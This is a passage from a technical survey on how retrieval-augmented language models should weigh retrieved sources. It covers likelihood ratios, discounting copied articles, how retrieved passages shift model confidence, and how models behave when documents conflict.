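$$\text{agreement: } \frac{r}{1-r} \qquad\qquad \text{contradiction: } \frac{1-r}{r}$$

The poor sources above have a reliability of 0.6. If their reliability were 0.95, a contradiction would lower the estimate to 0.11, and if it were 0.5, the estimate would stay at 0.70.

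Agreement is stronger evidence on questions with many possible answers, because a wrong source and a wrong model will often give different wrong answers. Suppose a question has ten equally likely wrong dates and the source is right 60% of the time. The source then agrees with a wrong answer only 4% of the time, so agreement is 15 times as likely when the model is right and raises an estimate of 0.70 to 0.97. On a yes/no question, agreement from the same source would raise it only to 0.78. Much of this advantage disappears if the source and the model share a popular misconception.

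### Three copies of one article

A system can multiply the likelihood ratios of several sources if the sources are independent. Here, independent means that once we know whether the answer is right, one source's verdict does not help predict another's.

Three independent articles that agree with the answer in the first example would have a combined ratio of 8 × 8 × 8, or 512, and would raise the estimate to 0.999. If the second and third articles are copies of the first, the correct estimate is still 0.95. Counting copies as independent is just as serious an error when the articles contradict the answer. Three copies of a mistaken article could lower the estimate for a right answer to 0.001, when a single article justifies lowering it only to 0.16.

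Copying is common in news. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales examined 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. They consider this a lower bound because many of the matching articles were outside the sample. In a set of 150 linked pairs, 52 were copies of a news agency's story, 40 came from papers with the same owner, 22 were syndicated, and 27 were false matches, mostly due to shared standard text.

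How much agreement or contradiction matters depends on where each source got its information, which a prompt in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) calls the source's "evidence root". A reprint or paraphrase has the same root as the original, whereas two reporters who each interview witnesses to one event have different roots. *Show Me the Work* (2025), a study of professional fact-checkers, reports that they put most weight on primary sources. Automated systems tend to use secondary sources such as Wikipedia and news articles, where shared roots are harder to see.

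Many sources are partly dependent. For *k* numerical estimates with normally distributed errors and a correlation of *ρ* between any two of them, the equivalent number of independent sources is:

$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated exact values for a yes/no case in which one source issues three reports, each with a 65% chance of being correct. The table compares the formula with their values for three reports that agree:

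| Correlation between reports | Formula | Exact value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.88 | 1.70 |
| 0.6 | 1.36 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The formula slightly overstates the evidence here but is far better than counting three full reports. Wu proposes the same discount for sources with a common origin and calls it an approximation. In the opera house example, three agreeing articles with a correlation of 0.5 would count as 1.5 articles and raise the estimate to 0.98.

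Two reports from one outlet can be dependent even if neither copies the other. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) points out that this happens when the outlet's reliability is uncertain. If the outlet turns out to be careless, both reports lose value.

### Correcting for copies

Shao and colleagues found that telling a model to count each source once can make its estimates worse as well as better. They gave four commercial models six reports from two sources, told them how reliable and correlated the reports were, and compared the models' probabilities with the exact answer. When reports from the same source had independent errors, claude-opus-5-5 and gpt-6.1-sol followed the instruction almost perfectly in all 744 cases. Their mean squared distance from the exact probability rose by 0.044 because the instruction made them discard useful reports. For claude-haiku-5-5,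 the instruction increased this distance by about 0.03 when the errors were independent and reduced it by about 0.03 when the reports were exact copies.

Smaller models can be very sensitive to copies of the same report. Metales and colleagues showed several models false claims about invented people. A 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims when given one report and 71% when given three identical reports from different outlets. The 14-billion-parameter phi4 went from 21% to 90%. Adding a note that all the reports came from one wire story made no significant difference to either model, but Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims when given the note. Other models may be less easily misled. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most of the models it tested gave exact repetitions much less weight than separate messages.

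A safer approach is to remove copies before the model or checker reads them. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into 15,084 real articles, grouped the reports that appeared to be copies, and showed phi4 one report from each group. The share of false claims it accepted fell from 57–67% to 9% for plain copies. The share of true claims it accepted also fell, by 2.4 percentage points.

Reworded copies are harder to detect than lightly edited ones. A text-similarity detector caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that language models had rewritten. A second test, which looks for names missing from the earlier article, identified most of those rewrites but only 17% of naturally occurring articles derived from a common source.

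### How far real systems estimate the ratios

To estimate the ratios, a developer takes answers already graded as right or wrong, runs the retriever and the checker on them, and calculates how often each result occurs in each group. These rates include the effects of the search, the sources and the checker's mistakes. Wu notes that the graded answers must be different from those used to test the system.

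Test sets often contain few wrong answers, so the rate at which passages agree with them is uncertain. If a test set has 50 wrong answers and the passages agree with five, the rate is 10%, as in the first example. But the count could easily have been three or eight by chance, and agreement would then raise the estimate to 0.97 or 0.92. The rates may also change with the subject, so ratios measured on encyclopedia questions may not apply to medical ones.

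Many published systems use substitutes for likelihood ratios. Wu derives a method for adding up the logarithms of likelihood ratios, but his system still uses hand-set weights of 0, 0.3 and 1. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies a passage's relevance by 0.95 if it comes from a peer-reviewed source and by 0.50 if it comes from a blog, and describes these values as assumptions. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) prompts a model to update "significantly", "moderately" or "minimally" depending on the source, without giving any numbers. The "retrieval-trust weight" in Biau and Boyer's *A note on k-NN gating in RAG* (2026) measures how close the retrieved items are to the question, which indicates whether they are relevant but not whether they are true.

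Credibility ratings are closer to what the formula needs, but their effect depends on where a system applies them. Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, collected 611 claims for which a web search returned both supporting and refuting pages. Adding expert credibility scores to the ranking of passages lowered Llama 3.1's accuracy from 71.4% to 67.8%, while ranking passages by relevance and describing each source in the prompt raised it to 73.2%. One reason they give for the drop is that a credible source may not contain the most relevant evidence. Bayes' rule also suggests using reliability to weight a passage after the search has found it.

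*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) gives the most direct estimates of source reliability. Its method first gives every source equal weight and takes a vote on the answer to each of a set of questions. It then scores each source by how often it agrees with the winning answers, adjusts the weights and repeats. For three real sources, two politicians and a social media account, it estimated reliabilities of 0.18, 0.54 and 0.66. Fact-checkers or the researchers had found the shares of true statements from these sources to be 0.17, 0.61 and 0.74.

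These figures are close enough to be useful, but they measure how often a source is right, not how often its passages agree with a model's right and wrong answers. The method also needs many other sources for comparison, which specialised topics often lack. Because it relies on voting, outlets that copy the same errors could outvote an accurate source and receive high reliability scores.

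## How retrieved passages change the model's own confidence

A system that updates an estimate with retrieved evidence needs a starting estimate, and the model's own confidence is an obvious source. But passages in the prompt change that confidence as well as the answer. Models usually become more confident when given passages, even if the passages are irrelevant or the answer is wrong.

### Likelihood before retrieval

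The correlation Zenn and Geiping found between likelihood and accuracy without retrieval can make likelihood look more useful for judging a single answer than it is. They sorted the answers to each test set by likelihood, divided them into ten bins and correlated each bin's average log-likelihood with its accuracy. If accuracy rose steadily from 45% in the lowest bin to 55% in the highest, the correlation would be close to 1, but likelihood would barely separate right answers from wrong ones.

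The correlation also tended to be stronger where models were more accurate. Developers often add retrieval because a model answers certain questions badly on its own, so likelihood may be least informative on the questions for which they most need it.

Raising the probability a model assigns to its answers doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. Zenn and Geiping varied the settings of eight methods for generating answers, such as the sampling temperature, which controls how random token choice is. The changes almost always produced answers with a higher probability, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose. Adding passages to the prompt can also raise an answer's probability, because words that already appear in the prompt become easier to predict.

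### How confidence should change

Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, set out five axioms for how a passage should change a model's uncertainty. They compare the answer a model gives without a passage with its answer to the same question when the prompt includes one:

| Axiom | Answer | Passage | Uncertainty should |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stays the same | Supports it | Fall |
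| 2 | Stays the same | Contradicts it | Rise |
| 3 | Changes | Contradicts the old answer, supports the new one | Fall |
| 4 | Changes | Supports the old answer, contradicts the new one | Rise |
| 5 | Stays the same | Irrelevant | Stay about the same |

Suppose a model gives 1965 as the year the Sydney Opera House opened, and gives the same answer after receiving a passage with the year 1973. According to the second axiom, its uncertainty should now be higher. If *U* is the uncertainty, *M* the model, *q* the question, *c* the passage and *r* the unchanged answer, then:

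$$c \text{ contradicts } r \;\Rightarrow\; U(M(q), r) < U(M(q, c), r)$$

The axioms assume that the passage is accurate and doesn't contradict itself, so any answer it contradicts is wrong. The third and fourth axioms then follow from requiring that wrong answers always have higher uncertainty than right ones. This requirement amounts to an AUROC of 1, so no practical estimator will satisfy the axioms for every answer, but they are useful for measuring how often and in which cases an estimator fails.

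The second axiom is an intuition, and it depends heavily on the passage being accurate, since a contradiction from an unreliable source is weak evidence. Soudani and colleagues acknowledge that the axioms also don't cover the case where the model changes its answer and the passage contradicts both answers.

### How it changes in practice

Soudani and colleagues tested seven uncertainty estimators on 3,000 questions from each of three sets: NQ-open, TriviaQA and PopQA. They used two open models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Mistral, and sampled ten answers to each question. The simplest estimator, predictive entropy (PE), is the average negative log-likelihood of the *B* sampled answers $r_b$ to a prompt *x*:

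$$\text{PE} = -\frac{1}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \ln p(r_b \mid x)$$

PE is 0.11 if every sampled answer has a likelihood of 0.9, and 0.69 if every one has a likelihood of 0.5. Semantic entropy first groups answers with the same meaning, so that "1973" and "in 1973" count as one answer. Two more estimators modify PE and semantic entropy by giving extra weight to the tokens that matter most to the meaning. The other three measure how much the texts of the sampled answers differ, without using probabilities. One of them, EigV, roughly counts the distinct meanings among the answers.

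The table gives average uncertainty for Llama 2 on PopQA, before and after a keyword search added passages to the prompt:

| Answer | Expected change | PE | EigV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, unchanged | Fall | 0.74 → 0.42 | 1.95 → 1.17 |
| Wrong, unchanged | Rise | 1.07 → 0.75 | 2.45 → 1.34 |
| Wrong, then right | Fall | 1.38 → 0.35 | 4.13 → 1.14 |
| Right, then wrong | Rise | 0.93 → 0.64 | 2.59 → 1.45 |

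Uncertainty fell in all four groups, although the two PE decreases that go against the axioms were not statistically significant. When the answer stayed the same, PE fell by 0.32 on average whether the answer was right or wrong. The size of the drop is therefore almost no help in judging whether an answer is correct. The level of uncertainty after retrieval is still somewhat informative, because wrong answers remain more uncertain than right ones on average.

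These groups come from comparing the model's answers with the reference answers, not with the passages. Some of the unchanged wrong answers may have had passages that didn't address the question, and the second axiom wouldn't apply to those. But when Soudani and colleagues used an NLI model to judge whether the passage contradicted the answer, the estimators again failed the second and fourth axioms.

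Even irrelevant documents lowered the models' measured uncertainty, in one case sharply. For Mistral on PopQA, a measure of the spread among sampled answers fell from 0.68 without documents to 0.03 with an irrelevant one. It was 0.04 with a relevant document, so the measure couldn't be used to tell useful evidence from useless text. For Llama 2, an irrelevant document lowered average predictive entropy (PE) from 1.29 to 1.11.

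This decrease must come from questions where Llama 2 changed its answer, because PE rose slightly, from 0.897 to 0.909, where the answer stayed the same. An irrelevant document can therefore lead a model to a different answer that it gives with more confidence. The small rise counts as a violation of the fifth axiom because it is statistically significant, but with so many questions, even a small change can be significant. For Llama 2, only the two estimators that weight tokens by meaning partly satisfied this axiom. For Mistral, all seven estimators satisfied it on PopQA but not on the other two datasets.

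### What a correction can repair

To correct the estimators, Soudani and colleagues multiply the uncertainty of an answer written with passages by a factor that depends on how well the passages support it. If $r_1$ is the answer without passages and $r_2$ the answer with them, the corrected uncertainty is:

$$U_{\text{cal}} = \left(k_4 - k_1 E(r_1, r_2) - k_2 R(r_1) - k_3 R(r_2)\right) \times U$$

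*E* measures whether the two answers mean the same, and *R* measures how well the passages support an answer. Both run from 0 to 1. Soudani and colleagues chose the weights using 300 questions from each set. With MiniCheck as the checker, the weights $k_1$ to $k_4$ were 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 and 1.20, which gives these factors in the clearest cases:

| Case | Factor |
|---|---|
| Same answer, fully supported | 0.20 |
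| New answer supported, old answer unsupported | 0.30 |
| Same answer, unsupported | 1.15 |
| New answer unsupported, old answer supported | 1.15 |

The correction improved the ranking of right and wrong answers. For Llama 2 with a neural retriever, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.67 to 0.76 on NQ-open and from 0.64 to 0.72 on PopQA. The correction puts nearly all its weight on the support for the final answer, so it mainly combines retrieval compatibility with the model's uncertainty.

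The correction does much less for wrong answers that stay the same. The factor is at most 1.20, so it can raise the 0.75 in the earlier table only to 0.90, still below the 1.07 before retrieval. Even after the correction, the second axiom held for fewer than half of the relevant answers with every estimator that Soudani and colleagues corrected for Llama 2. For PE on NQ-open, the share fell from 48% to 37%, while AUROC rose from 0.65 to 0.70. The benefit apparently comes mostly from lowering the uncertainty of supported answers. MiniCheck also gives low scores to both contradicted answers and answers the passages don't mention, so the correction can't treat them differently.

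Another approach is to remove the passages and measure how the likelihood of the same answer changes. Fadeeva and colleagues use the likelihood without passages as one part of their system. Binz, Soudani and Hasibi (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation*, extend the idea to questions about images. They compute the answer's token probabilities with and without the passages and the image, then train a small model to predict from these probabilities whether the answer is right. This raised AUROC by 3.8% on average when the training and test conditions matched, but results were mixed when they applied the small model to answers from a different language model.

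### Stated confidence with noisy passages

Verbal confidence has similar problems. Liu and colleagues found an average ECE above 0.4 for four open models, but it varied widely between question sets. ECE was between 0.17 and 0.27 on StrategyQA, and between 0.57 and 0.76 on Bamboogle, which requires combining several facts. StrategyQA has yes/no questions, so even an overconfident model that guesses will often be right.

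To find out which passages cause the problem, Liu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write three kinds of unhelpful passage. Counterfactual passages support a wrong answer, relevant passages discuss the subject without answering the question, and irrelevant passages are about something else. The team then compared prompts that contained only a correct passage with prompts that also contained two unhelpful passages of the same kind. They tested two 8-billion-parameter models, an ordinary Llama 3.1 and a DeepSeek version of Llama that writes out its reasoning.

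Counterfactual passages hurt calibration the most. The paper reports that ECE rose by an average of 31.6% for the ordinary Llama and 35.1% for the DeepSeek version, while average confidence stayed about level. The models chose one of the competing answers and stated about as much confidence as when there was no conflict. If, hypothetically, confidence stays at 90% while accuracy falls from 85% to 55%, the gap between them grows from 5 points to 35.

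Irrelevant and merely relevant passages raised average confidence, even though they added nothing that could help answer the question. AUROC fell, more with irrelevant passages than with relevant ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that the additional text makes models falsely certain. The experiment can't fully separate the effect of passage type from that of text length, because the comparison prompts contained one passage and the others three. A test with three correct passages would help show how much of the effect comes from length alone.

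### Training a model to judge its passages

Liu and colleagues propose three rules for how a model should respond to such passages:

| Rule | When it applies | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict independence | Some passages are counterfactual | Give the answer and confidence it would give without passages |
| Noise invariance | Some passages are irrelevant | Give the answer and confidence it would give without those passages |
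| Parametric fallback | No passage contains the correct answer | Ignore all passages and answer from memory |

The second rule closely resembles the fifth axiom. The axioms and the first rule start from opposite assumptions. Soudani and colleagues assume that the passage is accurate, whereas Liu and colleagues assume that a model can't reliably tell which of two conflicting passages is true.

NOVA trains a model on its own responses to follow these rules. Liu and colleagues assembled groups of three passages for questions from HotpotQA. Each group contained either a conflict, a correct passage with harmless noise, or no useful passage. The model wrote several responses for each group. In each response, it had to judge every passage, judge whether the group supported a single answer, and then give an answer and its confidence in it.

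Liu and colleagues then discarded responses that misjudged the passages or didn't apply the relevant rule in their reasoning. From the rest, they chose the response whose confidence had the lowest Brier score. After balancing the three kinds of group, they had about 2,000 examples for fine-tuning.

The table compares the average results on four question sets with those of the untrained models:

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
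|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.411 | 0.266 | 0.605 | 0.751 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0.366 | 0.264 | 0.730 | 0.768 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama, 8B | 0.407 | 0.311 | 0.657 | 0.679 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 7B | 0.437 | 0.344 | 0.654 | 0.723 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 10.9 percentage points on average, and accuracy held steady or improved for three of the four models. Calibration also improved with five passages instead of three, and with real search results instead of passages written by Gemini. But ECE stayed above 0.25 for all four models, a level Liu and colleagues describe as unsatisfactory.

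Putting the rules in the prompt, without any training, achieved about half of the average reduction in ECE but lowered AUROC for three of the four models. This suggests that the instructions mostly make a model state lower confidence, while training also helps it identify which answers deserve less confidence. Training only on answers and confidence figures, without the judgements about passages, made calibration worse for both DeepSeek models.

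These findings cover only short answers from fairly small models. Liu and colleagues didn't test larger or commercial models, and they note that a single confidence figure doesn't suit long answers that mix right and wrong claims.

### Should memory decide when passages conflict?

The rule of conflict independence is reasonable when conflicting passages are equally trustworthy. If two independent, equally reliable sources give opposite answers to a yes/no question, their likelihood ratios cancel out, and Bayes' rule leaves the model's estimate unchanged. The model is then right to answer from memory with its original confidence.

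In most other cases, the rule discards useful evidence. Suppose a model's memory doesn't help with a yes/no question, so each answer starts with a probability of 0.50. A source with a reliability of 0.95 supports "no", and one with a reliability of 0.60 supports "yes". The odds for "no" are (0.95/0.05) × (0.40/0.60), or 12.7, which is a probability of 0.93. Under the rule, the model would ignore both sources and stay at 0.50. It would also discard useful evidence if four independent sources of equal quality supported one answer and a fifth supported another.

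The rule is also least suitable for the questions that most need retrieval. A model may have no useful memory to fall back on when the question is about an event that happened after its training data ends. If the model has learned a common misconception, and retrieval returns an accurate passage alongside one that repeats the misconception, following the rule will lead it to give the wrong answer with its original high confidence.

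Liu and colleagues defend the rule as a way to avoid overconfidence, even when it doesn't correct the answer. But a model could lower its confidence and report the disagreement without ignoring the passages. Real search results often include dates, publishers and references to primary sources, which can help a model decide between conflicting passages. Source descriptions helped slightly with this in the experiment by Ge and colleagues.

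### Uncertainty across retrieval methods

Confidence also depends on how a system searches and combines what it finds. In *URAG*, Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026) compared eight RAG methods on questions about health, science, mathematics, code and general subjects. They turned open questions into multiple-choice ones so they could measure uncertainty by counting the options a model can't rule out. Most methods used a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters.

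The technique behind this count is called conformal prediction. A developer takes questions with known answers and records 1 minus the probability that the model gives to each correct option. The threshold $\hat{q}$ is the value that about 90% of these scores don't exceed. For a new question *x*, the prediction set contains every option *c* that passes the threshold:

$$S(x) = \{c : 1 - p_c(x) \leq \hat{q}\}$$

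With a threshold of 0.85, for example, the set includes every option with a probability of at least 0.15, so probabilities of 0.70, 0.18, 0.08 and 0.04 would give a set of two options. If new questions resemble the earlier ones, the set contains the correct option about 90% of the time. A larger set means more uncertainty. Nguyen and colleagues average the set sizes from this rule and a second rule that also considers how the options rank.

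Ordinary RAG raised average accuracy from 46% without retrieval to 63% and reduced the average set size from 2.9 options to 2.4. But on HealthVer, a dataset of health claims, accuracy rose from 45% to 54% while the set size stayed at about 2.6.

Across the eight methods, Nguyen and colleagues report a correlation of −0.76 between accuracy and set size, so more accurate methods tended to be less uncertain. Much of this correlation depends on one method, FiD, which used a weaker T5 model and was right only 31% of the time. Without FiD, the correlation calculated from the published averages is about −0.33.

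REPLUG is the clearest exception to the pattern. It runs the model separately with each passage and combines the probabilities, much like the original RAG system. Its accuracy was close to that of ordinary RAG, but its sets averaged 3.4 options instead of 2.4. When the passages support different answers, combining the probabilities spreads them over more options. The way a system combines passages can therefore change a model's confidence a lot while its accuracy stays similar.

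Nguyen and colleagues also added ten random documents to the ten that each search returned. This made little difference on a set of coding questions that Llama already answered well without retrieval, but on two other question sets, most methods became less accurate and more uncertain. This seems to conflict with the other experiments, in which irrelevant text made models more confident. One likely reason is that conformal thresholds come from graded answers. If developers recalculate the thresholds for each condition, the prediction sets grow when accuracy falls, even if the model's own probabilities remain high.

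Text that isn't evidence can also change a model's choices. In another test, Nguyen and colleagues showed the model confidence scores for its options but swapped the highest score with a lower one. The passages and the options stayed the same, yet accuracy fell and uncertainty rose for most methods.

### Checking whether an answer survives a different search

Some systems search several times, using what they find to decide what to look for next. To find the birthplace of the architect of the Sydney Opera House, a system might first search for the architect and then for Jørn Utzon's birthplace. A mistake in the first search can make the later searches and the final answer wrong, and the model may still assign that answer a high probability.

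Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, propose a method called R2C that changes the process and checks whether the answer stays the same. It works as follows:

1. The system answers the question normally and saves each step of its reasoning, including its search queries.
2. R2C picks one of three changes at random and applies it to a random step.
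3. The system continues from there, with new searches if necessary, until it reaches an answer.
4. R2C repeats the second and third steps, ten times in the main experiments, and counts how often the new answer matches the original.

The confidence in the original answer *r* is the share of the *B* new answers $r_b$ that match it:

$$C = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbf{1}[r_b \text{ matches } r]$$

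The first type of change rewords a search query, which may bring up different documents. The second tells the model to treat what it has found so far as unhelpful or misleading and to search again. The third, which always comes at the end, has the model summarise the documents and check whether they support the answer and whether the answer addresses the question. If the answer fails this check, the system searches again.

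Soudani and colleagues tested R2C on five search systems that used models with 7 billion parameters from the Qwen family, with 500 questions from each of three sets. The table gives average AUROC for R2C and some alternatives:

| Method | What it measures | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | Likelihood of sampled answers | 0.49 |
| Semantic entropy | Likelihood grouped by meaning | 0.58 |
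| Retrieval-retained consistency | Agreement after rewriting only the final step | 0.71 |
| Self-consistency | Agreement between runs from the start | 0.74 |
| Reasoning consistency | Agreement after restarting from a random step | 0.77 |
| P(True) | Probability that the model calls its answer true | 0.77 |
| R2C | Agreement after changing a step | 0.82 |

Predictive entropy did no better than guessing. On PopQA questions with a system called ReAct, its AUROC was 0.37, meaning wrong answers tended to appear more certain than right ones.

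Comparing the consistency methods suggests that changing the search is important. Retrieval-retained consistency keeps the documents and rewrites only the final step, so it mostly tests whether the model reads the same text in the same way. It used about 6 different documents per question, compared with 15 for self-consistency and 25 for R2C. R2C also did better than the other consistency methods with both Gemma 2 and GPT-4o-mini.

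The result for P(True) is less dependable. Liu and colleagues tested the same technique with Qwen 2.5 on single-search questions and found an average AUROC of only 0.56. Small differences in the prompt or the task may greatly affect how well P(True) performs.

With only three new runs, R2C reached an AUROC of about 0.77, close to what self-consistency and reasoning consistency achieved with ten. The three runs generated about 700 tokens, compared with about 1,700 for the other two methods. These figures don't include the searches or the processing of the documents they return. The runs don't depend on each other, so a system can do them at the same time and add little more than the delay of one extra answer.

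Soudani and colleagues also used the score to decide when a system should abstain, with a threshold of 0.9. They counted a decision as correct if the system gave a right answer or withheld a wrong one. R2C made the correct decision 80.3% of the time on average, compared with 75.4% for reasoning consistency. But the systems answered only 28% of the questions correctly, so one that always abstained would have scored 72%.

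The benefit varies between question sets. On PopQA, R2C scored 79%, compared with 63% for always abstaining. On MuSiQue, where questions require several steps and the systems were right only 13% of the time, R2C and always abstaining both scored about 87%. A system can therefore get a high abstention score on hard questions by abstaining on nearly all of them.

An answer can also stay the same through every change and still be wrong. All the runs use the same model and search the same collection, so if several pages repeat an error, different queries may retrieve it.

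## What models do when the evidence conflicts

Retrieved passages can conflict with a model's parametric knowledge, which it learned in training, or with each other. A passage that says the Sydney Opera House opened in 1973 conflicts with parametric knowledge if the model would answer 1965 without retrieval. If another passage gives 1965, the model has to choose between the two passages, whether or not it learned a date in training.

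Some evidence only appears to conflict. An article from the 1950s and a recent encyclopedia may give very different costs for the opera house because the article reports an early estimate and the encyclopedia reports the final bill. Two critics can disagree about whether the building is beautiful without either getting a fact wrong. A checker that only looks for incompatible statements may count such differences against an answer, even though they aren't evidence that it is false.

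### Conflicts in real search results

*Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2024) found that Google Search returned conflicting passages for as many as 25% of unambiguous questions. *WikiContradict* (2024) tested models on 253 cases built from contradictions that Wikipedia's editors had identified, and the models often failed to recognise or handle the contradictions.

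Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, examined what these conflicts consist of. They took 458 questions from datasets likely to produce disagreement and collected about nine Google results for each. Two experts independently classified the results for each question and discussed any differences, and a third reviewed the outcome. The table gives their categories, the response they recommend for each, and the number of questions:

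| Category | Example | Recommended response | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | The Titanic sailed "on 10 April 1912" or "in April 1912" | Answer directly | 161 |
| Complementary information | Whether public transport is faster than driving, which depends on the city | Combine the partial answers | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research | Whether fasting benefits people with diabetes | Summarise the debate neutrally | 115 |
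| Outdated information | How many countries recognise same-sex marriage | Prefer the latest figure | 62 |
| Misinformation | A page gives the date of a television season's last episode as its release date | Disregard the false source | 5 |

Only 5 of the 297 conflicts came from misinformation. Cattan and colleagues think this is because search engines rank misleading pages lower, and they caution that the proportions depend on which questions they chose. Still, most laboratory experiments use false documents, which seem to be the rarest source of conflict in ordinary search results.

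Short passages can also appear to conflict when the full texts do not. For the question "When did Toyota first come?", Google's snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, among other years. The full articles showed that the years referred to different events, such as the founding of different divisions and the release of the first cars. A checker that reads only the snippets would wrongly report a contradiction.

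The open and commercial models that Cattan and colleagues tested generally gave accurate answers that followed from the sources, but they often failed to give the kind of response that suited the conflict, such as a summary of a debate. Prompting them to first consider the type of conflict substantially improved their responses.

### From memory to competing sources

Early research concentrated on conflicts between the supplied text and a model's stored knowledge. *When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) cites Longpre and colleagues (2021) as evidence that models can be brittle when the two disagree. In 2022, Chen, Zhang and Choi proposed recalibrating models to reflect conflicting evidence.

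Context-aware decoding is one remedy for models that rely too much on memory. It compares the model's token scores with and without the retrieved passages and favours the tokens that the passages make more likely (Li, Khondaker and colleagues, 2026, *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*). This helps if the passages are right and the memory is out of date. But it treats the passages as a single block, so it can't help a model choose between them.

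Newer models still have trouble when sources conflict. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) combines evidence from text and a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things. When the evidence was consistent, Qwen3-8B's answer exactly matched the reference answer 76.3% of the time. This fell to 52.4% on one set of conflicts between the two sources and to 7.6% on another.

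### One correct document and one incorrect document

Han and colleagues studied how conflicting evidence affects a model's confidence as well as its accuracy, using HealthContradict, a set of 920 yes/no health questions. Each question comes with two web pages, one that supports the correct answer and one that contradicts it. These are ordinary pages, many written informally, rather than medical papers. For a question about vaping, for example, one page warns of "popcorn lung" and the other says vaping is harmless.

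Six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters answered every question under five conditions: with no document, with only the correct one, with only the incorrect one, and with both documents in either order. Han and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model gave to "yes" and "no" as its next token, rescaled them to add up to 1, and took the larger as its confidence. The table gives averages over the six models:

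| Documents in the prompt | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.824 | 0.665 | 0.151 | 0.157 |
| Correct only | 0.916 | 0.813 | 0.057 | 0.068 |
| Correct, then incorrect | 0.825 | 0.754 | 0.084 | 0.134 |
| Incorrect, then correct | 0.714 | 0.654 | 0.168 | 0.230 |
| Incorrect only | 0.425 | 0.477 | 0.456 | 0.474 |

A correct document improved every model's accuracy. An incorrect document lowered average accuracy from 0.824 to 0.425, a much larger change than the gain from a correct one. This drop means that at least 48% of the answers that were right without a document became wrong with an incorrect one.

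When models were given only the incorrect document, their confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.477, slightly worse than guessing. Accuracy was 0.425 and ECE was 0.456, so average confidence could have been as high as 0.88.

The prompts probably explain part of this. The models were instructed to answer from their parametric knowledge when they had no documents, but "based on the given contextual knowledge" when they did, so a model that repeated a false document was also following its instructions. Models might repeat false documents less often if they were instructed to weigh the text against their parametric knowledge.

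With both the correct and the incorrect document in the prompt, average accuracy was no higher than with no documents. Confidence changed much less than accuracy. When Han and colleagues put the incorrect document before the correct one, average accuracy fell by 20 percentage points compared with the correct document alone, but confidence fell by only 6. Adding the correct document to the incorrect one raised accuracy by 29 or 40 points, depending on the order, but changed average confidence by less than one point. Han and colleagues conclude that uncertainty often reflects which document the model follows rather than the contradiction itself.

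Calibration differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. With the incorrect document first, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.260 for Phi-4 but 0.022 for Meditron3-8B, a model adapted for medicine. Meditron3-8B was wrong on 29% of the questions in that condition, but its average confidence was close to its accuracy.

### How the order changes the answer

Reversing the two documents changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of a model's answers. All six models were more accurate when the correct document came first:

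| Model | Accuracy, correct first | Accuracy, incorrect first | Answers that changed | Followed the first document in both orders | Followed the second document in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 70.5% | 61.5% | 25.1% | 17% | 8% |
| Meditron3, 8B | 78.5% | 71.3% | 16.5% | 12% | 5% |
| Phi-4, 14B | 84.7% | 65.3% | 25.2% | 22% | 3% |
| Qwen3, 4B | 86.6% | 72.9% | 16.7% | 15% | 2% |
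| Qwen3, 8B | 91.1% | 75.9% | 16.5% | 16% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 83.6% | 81.5% | 11.4% | 7% | 5% |

The last two columns follow from the others. The documents take opposite sides on a yes/no question, so a model whose answer changes must have followed whichever document was in the same position both times. If *a* is the share of questions on which it followed the first document in both orders and *b* the share on which it followed the second, then:

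$$a + b = \text{share of changed answers} \qquad a - b = \text{difference in accuracy}$$

Nearly all of Qwen3-8B's changed answers favoured the first document, whereas about a third of Llama's favoured the second. A developer therefore can't correct for order just by assuming that every model gives the first document too much weight. For Qwen3.5-9B, the difference in accuracy between the two orders was not statistically significant.

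The order of the documents can reverse a model's answer. Asked "Can exercise lower cholesterol?", Qwen3-8B answered "yes" when the correct document came first and "no" when the incorrect one did, each time with a probability that rounds to 1.000. One quoted passage states that workouts can raise protective HDL cholesterol and lower triglycerides, and the other that exercise "doesn't directly lower cholesterol". These could both be true, so a careful answer would explain the distinction instead of choosing a side.

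Running each question with the documents in both orders is a simple way to find unstable answers. Based on the published averages, a system that answered only when the two runs agreed would answer about 81% of the questions and get about 83% of those right. If it answered every question, it would get 71% or 83% right, depending on the order. The check therefore protects against the less accurate order, but it can't detect a model that prefers the incorrect document wherever it appears.

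### A score for deciding when to abstain

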